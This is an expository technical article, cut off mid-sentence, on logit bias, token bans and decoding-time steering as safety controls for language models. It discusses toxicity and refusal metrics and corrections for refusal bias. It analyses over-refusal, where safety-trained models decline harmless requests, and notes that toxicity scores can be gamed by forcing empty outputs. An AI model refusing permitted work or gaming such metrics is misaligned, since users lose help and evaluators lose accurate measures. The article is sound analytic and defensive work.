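# Logit-Level Control and the Safety of Language Model Outputs

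## How a token bias changes what a model writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses those scores to pick one. Logit-level control changes the scores before the pick, from outside the model and without retraining it. To keep a slur from appearing, an operator can subtract a large number from its score at every step. To get more refusals of dangerous requests, an operator can raise the scores of words that usually begin refusals.

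People disagree about whether this simple arithmetic makes outputs safer. The security firm IOActive, in an introduction to logits for general readers, presents such adjustments as a way to improve safety, but warns that careless or hostile ones could release content that a model normally withholds. Some practitioners hold that fixed bans and biases help, while others expect much benefit only from corrections that software recalculates at each step. A more sceptical view is that suppressing a behaviour at the output only masks it, leaving the underlying capability and tendency in place.

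### From prompt to token

The first step is tokenization, in which a program splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each one. In IOActive's example, "The cat sat on the" becomes five tokens with the numbers 976, 9059, 10139, 402 and 290. Tokens do not correspond exactly to words. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an account from GPT-3's first months by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, uses the word "Paris" as an example. "Paris" at the start of a text is one token, and " Paris" with a space before it is another. The rare lower-case " paris" has no token of its own, so GPT-3 builds it from " par" and "is".

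The network passes these numbers through its layers and returns one logit for each entry in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-3. Hugging Face's *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024) describes logits as raw, unnormalized scores. They can be negative, they do not sum to anything in particular, and only the differences between them matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

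p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with logits of 3 for "mat", 2 for "hat" and 1 for "rat". Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Software then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after some reshaping. Temperature is a constant that divides all the logits. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and this repeats until the model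 produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. A change to the logits at one step can alter all later logits, but only if it leads the software to choose a different token, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step.

### The odds rule

A token bias is a number b(v) that software adds to the logit of token v before the softmax:

z'(v) = z(v) + b(v).

Its effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability that the token comes next divided by the probability that it does not. By the softmax formula, the odds of v are exp(z(v)) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens. If v alone receives a bias b, the numerator grows by a factor of e^b and the denominator stays as it was. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of the token by e^b, whatever the odds were before. In terms of probability,

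p' = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b).

A token with a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A bias of −2 multiplies those odds by e^−2, about 0.135, which leaves odds of 0.058 and a probability of about 0.055. A bias of −100 multiplies the original odds by about 4 × 10^−44, so in practice the token will never appear, though its probability is not exactly zero.

| Bias b | Factor e^b | Token that starts at 0.30 | Token that starts at 0.90 |
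|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 7.39 | 0.76 | 0.985 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.003 | 0.057 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
| −100 | 4 × 10^−44 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

The last column matters for safety because mild biases are weakest when the unwanted word is most probable. A bias of −2 makes a plausible token rare, but a token that had a very high probability remains the most likely choice.

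When a bias suppresses a token, the probability it loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. Latitude ran a small test of this by asking GPT-3 about the capital of France. Without a bias, " Paris" had a probability of about 41.3 per cent. With a bias of −1, the rule predicts 20.6 per cent, and the service returned 20.1. The rule also predicts that every other token gains by a factor of about 1.35, and " France" and " The" both did, to within a couple of per cent. GPT-3 still answered " Paris", because Latitude had set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, and " Paris" was still ahead of " par", at 17.9 per cent. Under greedy decoding, a bias has no effect at a given step unless it changes which token comes first.

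Temperature can also change the strength of the bias. OpenAI's API reference page *Completions* says that the service adds the bias to the logits before sampling. If the service divides by temperature after adding the bias, it scales the bias along with the logits, and the odds factor becomes e^(b/T). A bias of −2 then acts like −4 at a temperature of 0.5 and like −1 at a temperature of 2.

OpenAI's interface accepts bias values from −100 to 100, and the company describes −100 as a ban on the token and 100 as its exclusive selection. In a separate help article about getting a recipe site to mention microwaves, OpenAI reports that a bias of 1 often had no visible effect, 5 worked, and 10 produced the word too often. The odds rule explains these results. If the token started at a probability of 0.001 (an assumed figure), the three settings would raise it to about 0.003, 0.13 and 0.96. The useful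 range is narrow and depends on the token's starting probability.

### Small probabilities over many steps

A response contains hundreds of tokens, and a suppressed token can still be sampled at every step. Suppose a bias has left an unwanted token with a probability of 0.001 per step. The chance that it never appears in 300 steps is 0.999^300, or about 0.74, so it appears at least once in about 26 per cent of responses of that length. Over 3,000 steps, the figure is 95 per cent. To limit the token to 1 per cent of 300-token responses, an operator would have to reduce its probability to about 0.00003 per step, which takes a further bias of roughly −3.4.

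The calculation assumes that the token has the same probability at every step, but in real text the probability varies. A slur is very unlikely in the middle of a recipe and much more likely after a character in a story loses his temper. As long as each probability stays small, though, the chance that the token appears depends almost entirely on the sum of the probabilities over the whole response, which is 0.3 in this case. Truncation makes a larger difference. Under top-k or top-p sampling, a token with a probability of 0.001 will often fall outside the set of candidates and cannot be sampled, so the 26 per cent figure applies to sampling from the full distribution.

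When a word must never appear, operators ban it. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the reference for a widely used open-source library, describes tools that set a forbidden token's score to minus infinity. This makes the token's probability exactly zero at each step, so the chance of it appearing stays zero however long the output is.

### Fixed biases, sequence bans and context-dependent control

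The simplest intervention is a fixed bias, which is the same at every step and in every context. A token ban is its extreme case. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) study the most general form, in which software adds a single list of numbers to the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. They call the intervention deliberately weak because one list cannot encode behaviour that depends on the prompt or the text so far. Their experiments use mathematics and reasoning problems, so the results are relevant to what a fixed bias can do in general but do not establish whether it is useful for safety.

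Even a simple ban takes some care, because a word can have more than one token. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a model completes a name as "Donald John Trump Sr." A bias of −10 on "Trump" changes nothing, because in the middle of a sentence the model uses the token that begins with a space. The same bias on " Trump" yields "Donald John Harper". When Latitude let players ban words from their stories, it had to ban three single-token versions of "suddenly" in GPT-3's vocabulary, which differed in capitalization and leading spaces. Token numbers also differ between model families. A developer pointed out in *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company's help article listed "time" and " time" under their old GPT-3 tokenizer numbers, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used different ones. If someone copies a ban list between model families without converting the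 numbers, it will ban some unrelated tokens and leave the intended ones available.

Many words and all phrases consist of several tokens. Banning each of those tokens would also block every other word that contains them, so Hugging Face's library offers sequence bans, which apply the bias only to the last token of a sequence, and only when the text so far ends with all the tokens before it. The inference engine vLLM handles its list of forbidden words in the same way. This leaves other words available, but by the time the ban on " paris" takes effect, the model has already written " par" and has to continue from it. Hugging Face therefore suggests biasing the earlier tokens of a sequence as well, or using beam search, which keeps several partial texts and can abandon one that incurs a penalty. Latitude suppressed the first token of each multi-token word, and conceded that this sometimes blocked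 acceptable words that began the same way.

Context-dependent control computes the bias afresh at each step:

z'_t(v) = z_t(v) + b_t(v),

where b_t depends on the prompt and on everything up to step t. In software this takes the form of what vLLM calls a logits processor, a function that receives the tokens so far together with the logits for the next one and returns changed logits. A sequence ban also consults the text so far, but only for an exact match with a list, and in that respect it is much closer to a fixed ban.

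The difficult part is choosing b_t. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) surveys several methods. GeDi uses a second language model as a discriminator to guide the choice of tokens. DExperts combines the model's distribution with those of an "expert" and an "anti-expert". In work on toxicity, these are two small models, one of clean text and one of toxic text. FUDGE uses a predictor to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one will have a desired property. When the property is safety, this predictor estimates the value function, which is the probability that a response will end up safe given the prompt and the text so far. All of these methods need extra computation during generation, though not necessarily at every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only where the model's probability is spread over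 many candidates, and reports that steering between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens gave the best balance of alignment and computation.

### Other ways to change what a model writes

Surveys of the field separate methods that retrain a model from methods that act while it runs. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) divides the second group into prompting, manipulating the model's internal states, and decoding, which includes logit control.

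Fine-tuning continues training the model on new examples and alters its weights, the learned numbers that determine every logit it produces. The change lasts and can depend on context in complicated ways, but making it requires access to the weights. Prompting changes the input and leaves the weights alone. A system prompt can carry a conditional instruction, such as to discuss medication doses only with nurses, which a fixed bias cannot express. However, as Cohen and colleagues note, a prompt takes up some of the limited text that a model can process at once, while a bias takes up none. A prompt's effect on the logits also depends on how the model interprets it, whereas a token ban holds regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

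Activation steering is the method most easily confused with logit control, since it also acts during generation and leaves the weights untouched. It changes the network's activations, the intermediate numbers from which the logits are computed. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes the usual recipe: run the model on contrasting prompts, take the difference between its activations, and add that difference back in during later runs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) explains the underlying assumption that features of the text correspond to nearly separate directions among the activations, so a push along one direction can strengthen or weaken one behaviour. The push may also have unintended effects. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that changes to hidden states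 can damage what a model already knows about its tasks. A token bias changes the logits only after the network has computed them, and it affects later steps only through the tokens it causes the software to choose.

Unlike logit control, a filter reads text that the model has already written and withholds it if a classifier flags it. OpenAI's interface returns a special status code when its content filters have removed something from a response, and IOActive recommends such classifiers as an additional safeguard wherever customers can set biases. A filter can use the whole sentence, while logit control must act when only the beginning exists. But a filter cannot steer the text somewhere better; it can only block it or request another attempt.

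### How researchers measure safety

Most of the older evidence on logit control uses toxicity scores. The standard test set comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) and contains about 100,000 web sentences, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity. Each sentence is cut in half, and the model continues the first half. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites, gives the continuation a score between 0 and 1. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) gives the definition of toxicity behind the score, which is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment of the sort that drives people out of a discussion. It also describes the two summary figures that most papers report, both calculated from 25 continuations of each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores,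 averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores exceeds 0.5.

Both figures describe the worst of many continuations, and *Aya Model* (2024) points out that both rise with the number of continuations sampled. The arithmetic is the same as for suppressed tokens. If 3 per cent of a model's continuations are toxic, the chance of at least one among 25 is 53 per cent. A model with a toxicity probability of 0.5 can therefore be inoffensive nearly all the time, and results from different papers are comparable only when the number of continuations is the same.

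*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, notes that the Perspective classifier tends to flag African American Vernacular English, detects implicit toxicity poorly, and reduces many kinds of offence to a single number. Its weakness with implicit toxicity matters for token bans, because removing crude words, to which the classifier is sensitive, could lower the score without making the text any less hostile. Perspective's operators can also change the underlying model without notice, so *Whispering Experts* (2024) used a separate classifier to let others reproduce its results.

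A polite, accurate answer to a request for help with a crime need not be toxic, so researchers test for such answers by giving the model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) counted a response as a refusal if it opened with words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or contained "language model" anywhere. A manual check of 200 responses found these patterns reliable for ChatGPT at the time. They can mislead under logit control, because the bias may act on the matched words. If an operator raises the logit of "sorry", phrase matching will count more refusals even if harmful instructions follow the apology. An accurate count therefore needs a person or a second model to read the whole response.

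A model that refused every request would score perfectly on both tests. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, assigned a toxicity of zero to empty continuations and noted that an empty string could represent a chatbot declining to respond. Under that rule, an operator could reduce measured toxicity to zero by setting a bias of +100 on the end-of-text token. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The most informative requests for this are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer.

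A token bias can also make text less fluent, which is usually measured by perplexity. OpenAI shows developers how to calculate perplexity by averaging the negative logarithms of a text's token probabilities and taking the exponential of the result. A text whose tokens each had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A bias that forces the model to use unlikely words raises perplexity, provided that the probabilities come from the unmodified model or a separate one. The biased model's own probabilities would make its output seem more natural than it is. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, because dull, repetitive text also has very low perplexity.

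KL divergence measures how far a bias moves the model's probabilities from their original values. Banning a token of probability p produces a divergence of −ln(1 − p), which is 0.001 for a token at 0.001 and 0.36 for a token at 0.30. The divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of these amounts, so a ban adds almost nothing if the model would hardly ever have used the token, and adds more at the steps where the model was likely to use it.

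## The case for fixed bans and biases

Fixed bans act on the logits, from which the software picks every token of the output. A rule applied there therefore covers every word of every response, whatever the user types and however the network interprets it.

Fixed bans and biases also have practical advantages. Adding biases to a few hundred of some 50,000 logits takes almost no time compared with running the network. An operator can reverse a bias by deleting a line, whereas reversing fine-tuning means going back to an earlier copy of the weights and losing whatever else the training achieved. An auditor can see from a ban list which tokens it affects, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Customers without access to the weights can still set a bias if the company running the model allows it.

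The most distinctive advantage of a fixed ban is certainty. A token whose logit is minus infinity cannot appear, whatever the temperature or the other logits. A ban on a sequence of tokens is just as certain, because it acts at the only step where the software could complete the sequence. Neither an instruction to the model nor a classifier that reads its output offers a comparable guarantee.

The proof covers only one sequence of tokens, though, and many sequences can spell the same word. An eight-letter word can be divided into consecutive pieces in 128 ways, and any division whose pieces are all in the vocabulary produces the same text. Models normally use only one or two of these divisions, but banning the usual one makes the others relatively more likely. A correct ban must therefore either list every available division or track the letters written so far and block any token that would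 complete the word.

### From AI Dungeon to IOActive

Latitude was an early commercial user of the technique, in its game AI Dungeon. Some players banned "suddenly" from their stories because it tended to come just before their character's death, and Latitude set a bias of −100 on every single-token form of the word. For the game's safe mode, Latitude kept its own lists of inappropriate words, so players did not have to think of them. The lists varied with the kind of play, but some tokens were banned in every mode. At the time, OpenAI's interface accepted at most 300 biased tokens per request, enough for about 100 words if each had three forms, as "suddenly" did.

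When Latitude tested GPT-3 with a question about the capital of France, a bias of −10 on " Paris" led the model to output " paris" instead. After Latitude also suppressed " par", the first token of " paris", the output became "France is a country". The ban worked, but it removed the correct answer along with the word. This matters less in a story game than in a reference work, because a story can usually continue in many acceptable ways. A player who bans "suddenly" also objects to the word itself, so removing it achieves the whole aim.

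Latitude's account shows that a company could use such lists in a product with millions of players. It gives no figures for how often inappropriate passages appeared with and without the lists, and Latitude described logit bias as only one part of its approach.

IOActive makes the broader claim that adjusting logit bias enhances safety. It recommends a blacklist that operators update as new threats appear, but its post reports no experiment. Its only demonstration compares a model's next-word choices before and after a negative bias is applied to one word. This illustrates the softmax arithmetic but does not show whether the resulting responses are safer. The claim is plausible for the words on a list, but it needs evidence from other sources for anything beyond them.

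### Letting a corpus choose the biases

A list that somebody writes from memory will have gaps. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* proposes a method called SWAI, which derives the list from labelled texts and requires no training. The method first counts how often each token occurs in texts with the desired property, such as politeness, and in texts without it. The score of token v is the difference between its log-odds in the two collections:

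s(v) = ln(odds of v in the target texts) − ln(odds of v in the other texts).

A positive score means the token is more typical of the target texts. The method first adds a small amount to every count so that a token missing from one collection does not receive an infinite score.

Rare tokens can score highly by chance, so SWAI divides each score by its standard error to obtain a z-score. Suppose each collection contains 100,000 tokens. One token occurs 200 times in the target texts and 20 times in the others, while a rarer token occurs 10 times in the target texts and once in the others. Both score about 2.2 because they are roughly ten times as common in the target texts. The first token's z-score is 9.9 and the rarer token's is 2.2, because 220 occurrences are much better evidence than 11.

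During generation, the software takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by z-score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. By the odds rule, this multiplies the odds that the next token comes from the favoured half by about 4.5. A combined probability of 0.10 for that half becomes 0.33, and 0.50 becomes 0.82. The limit of 100 candidates prevents the bias from promoting words that make no sense in the sentence. SWAI is not quite a fixed bias, because the candidates change at every step, but its table of z-scores never changes and it does not try to judge what the text means.

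SWAI controls style well. When rewriting news articles at one of three reading levels, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 hit the requested level 84.5 per cent of the time with SWAI and 37.1 per cent with a prompt alone, as judged by GPT-4o. Human annotators recognized the intended level in 63 to 78 per cent of the SWAI texts, depending on the level. The comparison with prompting somewhat overstates SWAI's advantage, because the experiment used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions and so respond poorly to prompts. A further test gives better evidence that the table itself matters. Shuffling the scores among the tokens cut accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. When the target was elementary prose, using the table for a different level cut accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent.

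For toxicity, the paper reports the following figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50.25% | 100.00% | 0.50% | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 52.56% | 54.92% | 52.56% | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 76.92% | 72.22% | 58.28% | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 78.33% | 97.56% | 38.46% | 0.552 |

These scores measure how reliably each method produced the kind of text requested, not how well it prevented toxic text. The experimenters requested toxic continuations in some cases and non-toxic ones in others, and a method scored well if the judge's label matched the request. Recall is the share of toxic requests that produced toxic text. Precision is the share of toxic texts that came from toxic requests, and F1 combines the two. SWAI's recall of 38.46 per cent therefore means that it usually failed to make the model produce toxic text when asked to.

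SWAI's percentages are consistent with a test of 300 texts, in which 40 of 104 toxic requests and 1 of 196 non-toxic requests produced text that the judge classified as toxic. The second figure is the relevant one for safety, and it is very low. But prompting did at least as well, since its precision of 100 per cent means that no non-toxic request led to toxic text. The paper treats prompting as a failure because the model almost never produced toxic text when asked to. The table has no row for the unmodified model, so it cannot show whether steering towards non-toxic text made outputs any safer.

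Even the comparison with DExperts, which steers with two auxiliary models, is uncertain. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall. SWAI's F1 of 0.552 matches that definition, but DExperts' precision and recall would give 0.645, not the reported 0.585. The DExperts row may average over the toxic and non-toxic classes. If so, the comparable F1 for SWAI would be about 0.70, putting it ahead of DExperts.

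The published score table supports the claim that such methods are open to inspection. The token most typical of toxic text is " you", ahead of every obscenity, and the top 50 include " black", " woman" and " women". Steering towards non-toxic text would tend to make these words less likely and make " government", " company" and other vocabulary typical of news reports more likely. An auditor can find these entries in minutes and delete them, which would not be possible if a fine-tuned model had learned the same association, because it has no such table.

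### Correcting a bias left by safety training

A fixed correction makes most sense when the error is the same for every prompt. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, found such an error in safety-trained models. They trained a version of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, first on people's preferences for helpful answers and then on their preferences for safe ones. After the second stage, the model sometimes refused harmless requests, often with openings such as "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately".

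The researchers tested whether these refusals depended on the request by giving both versions of the model 500 prompts made of random tokens. They paired each prompt with a random partial response and compared the logits at each of the first 20 positions of the answer. The prompts contained nothing dangerous, but safety training had still raised the logits of words that open refusals. Stronger training produced a larger effect. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples whose answers began with such words did not eliminate it.

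The remedy, which the researchers call token-level safety-debiased inference, is to average the differences and subtract them. For position i in the answer,

b_i = average over random texts of (logits after safety training − logits before),

and the software uses

z'_i = logits after safety training − b_i.

The subtraction leaves much of the safety training intact because it removes only the average shift. Suppose safety training raised the logit of "Sorry" by 4 on random prompts, by 4 on a question about baking and by 10 on a question about making explosives. Subtracting 4 returns the logit to its original value on the baking question and leaves an increase of 6 on the explosives question. The method depends on the random prompts having little to do with the topics of the safety training. If they overlapped heavily, the average would include the intended effect, and subtracting it would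 undo the training.

In the main comparison, the correction raised the model's helpfulness win rate from 0.59 to 0.67 while its safety scores stayed high. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the starting model's on requests unlikely to provoke harmful content. The researchers measured safety with two classifiers on 4,488 harmful prompts in 66 categories, and the classifiers gave consistent results.

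They also counted how often the model answered harmless requests without using any of 53 refusal phrases, and the improvement on this measure was larger. But the measure is biased towards the method, because the correction acts directly on the words being counted. Tran and colleagues found responses that no longer apologised but were still unhelpful. The win rate is a better measure, and it suggests a moderate gain.

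This is the most direct evidence that a context-free correction can improve the balance between safety and helpfulness, though it comes from one small model and one set of safety preferences. The correction consists of 20 lists, one for each position, so it is slightly more flexible than a single fixed bias, but it does not depend on the prompt. Calculating it requires logits from the model both before and after safety training, which a developer will usually have but an outside customer will not. The correction also makes the model refuse less, so it helps with over-refusal but does not catch harmful answers that safety training missed.

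### Names that must be on a list

Fixed rules work best when software can check the required property on the string itself. Software can check whether a package called "google-protobuf" exists by looking up the name in a registry, but whether a paragraph is cruel depends on its meaning and its reader. When such a check is possible, the operator can replace the usual list of banned outputs with a list of permitted ones, and so does not need to foresee every bad output.

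Package names are also a security problem. Programmers install packages by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 16 models, which found that 19.7 per cent of recommended packages were invented. Models tend to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register one, publish malicious code under it and wait for somebody to follow a model's recommendation.

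Liu and colleagues built a tool that watches the model's output for a command that installs Python packages and leaves the logits unchanged elsewhere. Once the model starts writing a package name, the tool checks every candidate token against the 706,618 names in PyPI, the main Python registry. If adding a token would produce a string that no listed name begins with, the tool sets that token's logit to minus infinity. It allows a space or a new line only when the name is complete. Because the tool compares characters rather than tokens, it works however a name is split into tokens. The mask changes from step to step, but the tool computes it by exact matching against a fixed list, as in a sequence ban.

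The researchers tested five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated programming tasks. They compared the tool with retrieval, which adds real package names to the prompt, and with self-refinement, in which the model checks and rewrites its own answer. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that were invented and the tool's effect on generation time.

| Model | Unmodified | Retrieval | Self-refinement | PackMonitor | Time with PackMonitor |
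|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 0 | 1.13 times |
| CodeLlama | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 0 | 1.24 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.07 times |
| Llama 3 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 0 | 1.28 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 0 | 1.08 times |

Fine-tuning also left some invented packages. On a separate set of tasks, it reduced their rate from 16.14 to 2.66 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28 to 10.27 per cent for CodeLlama, while the tool again reduced it to zero. The models kept recommending packages. Four of them recommended slightly fewer than before, and CodeLlama recommended about 50 per cent more.

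The zeros follow from the design, since the tool enforces the same kind of list that defines an invented package. The experiment mainly shows that the tool's downsides were small. The tool also guarantees only that a package exists. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, a fresh copy of the registry will include it, and the tool will allow it. An operator worried about this needs a shorter list of vetted packages. The tool also ignores ordinary prose, so a model could still mention a nonexistent package in a sentence, and the user could then type the install command themselves.

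The same approach suits web addresses. Programs request data from online services at fixed addresses, using arguments that each service documents in a machine-readable specification. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, converted these specifications into rules for masking logits. This eliminated addresses, request types and arguments outside the specification. On 395 synthetic tasks, the rate of correct code also rose by an average of 209 or 143 per cent in relative terms, depending on how much of the request the prompt already contained. These gains started from a low base, since models got most of the tasks wrong without masking, but they show that ruling out impossible answers can lead a model to the right one.

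An output can comply with a ban and still be wrong. *AdapTrack* gives an example from code completion in which banning an outdated function name raised the probability of another name from 0.20 to 57.70 per cent. The two names, matrix_rank and matrix_power, begin the same way, so once the model had written the shared beginning, the ban left few ways to complete the name.

Restricting tool names matters for safety because an AI agent acts by writing the name of a tool, such as one that sends a message or deletes a record. A mask can ensure that the agent names only tools that exist. According to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), such a mask raised one model's rate of correct tool selection from 49.5 to 78.1 per cent. On a different test, it lowered another model's reliability score from 83.6 to 60.9 per cent, probably because it made the model more likely to name a tool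 when none was suitable.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none of them could, in English and Korean. A mask limited the output to the ten tool names and the word "None", so the models could always decline. Compared with free generation, the mask improved tool selection in all six combinations of model and language. But in four of the six, the models correctly declined less often, by as much as 29.5 percentage points.

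Softmax arithmetic suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model would begin a sentence such as "There is no suitable tool" with a probability of 0.80, and gives one tool's name 0.12 and "None" 0.08. The mask blocks the sentence, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives the tool 0.60 and "None" 0.40. Under greedy decoding, a model that was very likely to decline now calls a tool. Consistent with this, Lee found that the loss on individual requests rose steeply once the mask removed more than about 48 per cent of the model's probability.

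*Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that such masks do no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. A model that would have declined in a full sentence does not seem to meet that condition. An operator could try to meet it by getting the model to write "None" on its own before turning on the mask.

The alternative is to leave the logits unchanged and check the finished tool call. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that compares each call with the agent's tool registry before anything runs. It works with models whose logits are inaccessible, and it lets the model decline in its own words. But like any filter, it can only block a bad call or prompt another attempt.

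## Why one fixed bias cannot suit every context

Tran and colleagues could subtract the same numbers for every prompt because safety training had introduced the same error for every prompt. Most words are harder to correct because the right bias depends on context. "Kill" is alarming in a threat and routine in advice about stopping a computer program, so no single bias is right for both. Cohen and colleagues work out the best bias at each step, then examine when one fixed list of biases can replace it.

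### Deriving the ideal correction

The derivation starts from a score r(y) for a complete response y. For safety, the simplest score is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it isn't. An operator wants a high average score but also wants the model to go on writing much as it did before. Otherwise the best policy would be to give one harmless sentence in answer to everything. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the probabilities q(y) that maximize

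(average of r(y) under q) − τ · KL(q ‖ p),

where p(y) is the probability that the unmodified model gives to the response. The weight τ sets the price of moving q away from p. A large τ keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − τ ln(q(y)/p(y)) to have the same value for every response, and rearranging gives

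q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / constant.

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. With τ = 0.2, the factor is e^5, or about 148, for a safe response and 1 for an unsafe one. If the unmodified model answers a prompt safely 80 per cent of the time, the odds of a safe answer rise from 4 to about 594, a probability of 99.8 per cent.

Software chooses tokens, though, and not whole responses. To find the ideal probability of token v after a text h (the prompt and everything written so far), add up q(y) over all responses that begin with h followed by v. The sum equals the unmodified model's probability of reaching that point, multiplied by the average of exp(r/τ) over the endings that the unmodified model might write, and divided by the same constant. Call that average Z(h, v). The ideal next-token probabilities are then proportional to p(v | h) ·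 Z(h, v), and in terms of logits

z'(v) = z(v) + ln Z(h, v).

So the ideal bias on a token is the logarithm of the expected exponentiated score if the software chooses that token now. Only the differences between tokens' biases matter. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about training, relies on the same relation between the ideal probability of a partial text and its expected exponentiated score.

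When the score is simply safe or unsafe, Z depends on h and v only through the value function. If a response ends up safe with probability s after token v, then

Z = (1 − s) + s · exp(1/τ).

The value of s in the formula is hard to know because it is an average over every way the response could continue. Practical methods have to estimate it, and Hu and colleagues save computation by scoring only the model's most probable candidates at a step.

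### "Kill" in two contexts

Suppose "kill" has a probability of 0.20 as the next word in each of two responses. One answers a computing question and ends safely 99 per cent of the time, whichever word comes next. The other is a threat, and it ends safely only 10 per cent of the time after "kill" but 99 per cent of the time after any other word.

With τ = 0.2, a word that leads to a safe ending 99 per cent of the time has Z = 146.9. In the computing answer, every word has the same Z, so "kill" needs no correction. In the threat, "kill" has Z = 15.7, so its correction relative to the other words is ln(15.7/146.9), or about −2.23. By the odds rule, this correction reduces the probability of "kill" to 0.026.

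A fixed bias has to use one number for both texts. The midpoint is −1.117.

| Bias on "kill" | Probability in the computing answer | Probability in the threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fixed, −1.117 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Fixed, −2.23 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Ideal for each text | 0.20 | 0.026 |

The compromise makes "kill" much too rare in the computing answer, where suppressing it adds no safety, and leaves it about three times as likely as it should be in the threat. Raising or lowering the bias improves one text and worsens the other.

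The midpoint is also the right choice only if threats are as common as computing questions. If later steps receive the ideal correction, the best single bias for this step is the average of the two ideal biases, weighted by how often each text occurs. (The average is exact here because "kill" starts from the same probability in both.) If one text in a hundred is a threat, the weighted average is about −0.022, which lowers the probability of "kill" from 0.20 to 0.196. A bias tuned to ordinary traffic would therefore leave "kill" almost as likely in threats as before. An operator who wants a stronger effect has to decide that it is worth the lost usefulness elsewhere.

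The ideal probability of "kill" in the threat is as high as 0.026, even though the word usually leads to an unsafe ending, because the derivation assumes that software will correct the later steps too. After "kill", the unmodified model reaches a safe ending 10 per cent of the time, but ideal corrections to the rest of the response would raise that to 94 per cent. A safe response might continue, for example, with the character planning to kill time before a train.

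*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a value function that assumes the unmodified model writes the rest, and penalizes changes only to the next token's probabilities. The solution adds s/τ to each logit. For "kill" in the threat, the correction is (0.10 − 0.99)/0.2 = −4.45, which leaves a probability of 0.003. This differs from the earlier answer of 0.026 because the two rest on different assumptions about what happens next. A fixed bias cannot react to how the sentence develops, so an operator who relies on one has less reason to leave the word's probability at 0.026.

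### When one list is enough

A fixed list b(v) reproduces the ideal correction exactly if, for every text h that the model could reach,

ln Z(h, v) = b(v) + c(h).

The term b(v) depends only on the token, and c(h) depends only on the text. Since c(h) is the same for every candidate token, it cancels in the softmax, and only b(v) changes the token probabilities.

This condition can hold even when some texts are far more dangerous than others. If a hostile prompt divided Z by ten for every token, c(h) would absorb the change and the same list would still be right, though no choice of token at that step would help much. The condition fails when the danger of a token relative to its alternatives changes from one text to another, as it does with "kill". A word that an operator never wants comes much closer to satisfying it. Measured failures of word lists show how much harmful language consists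 of such words.

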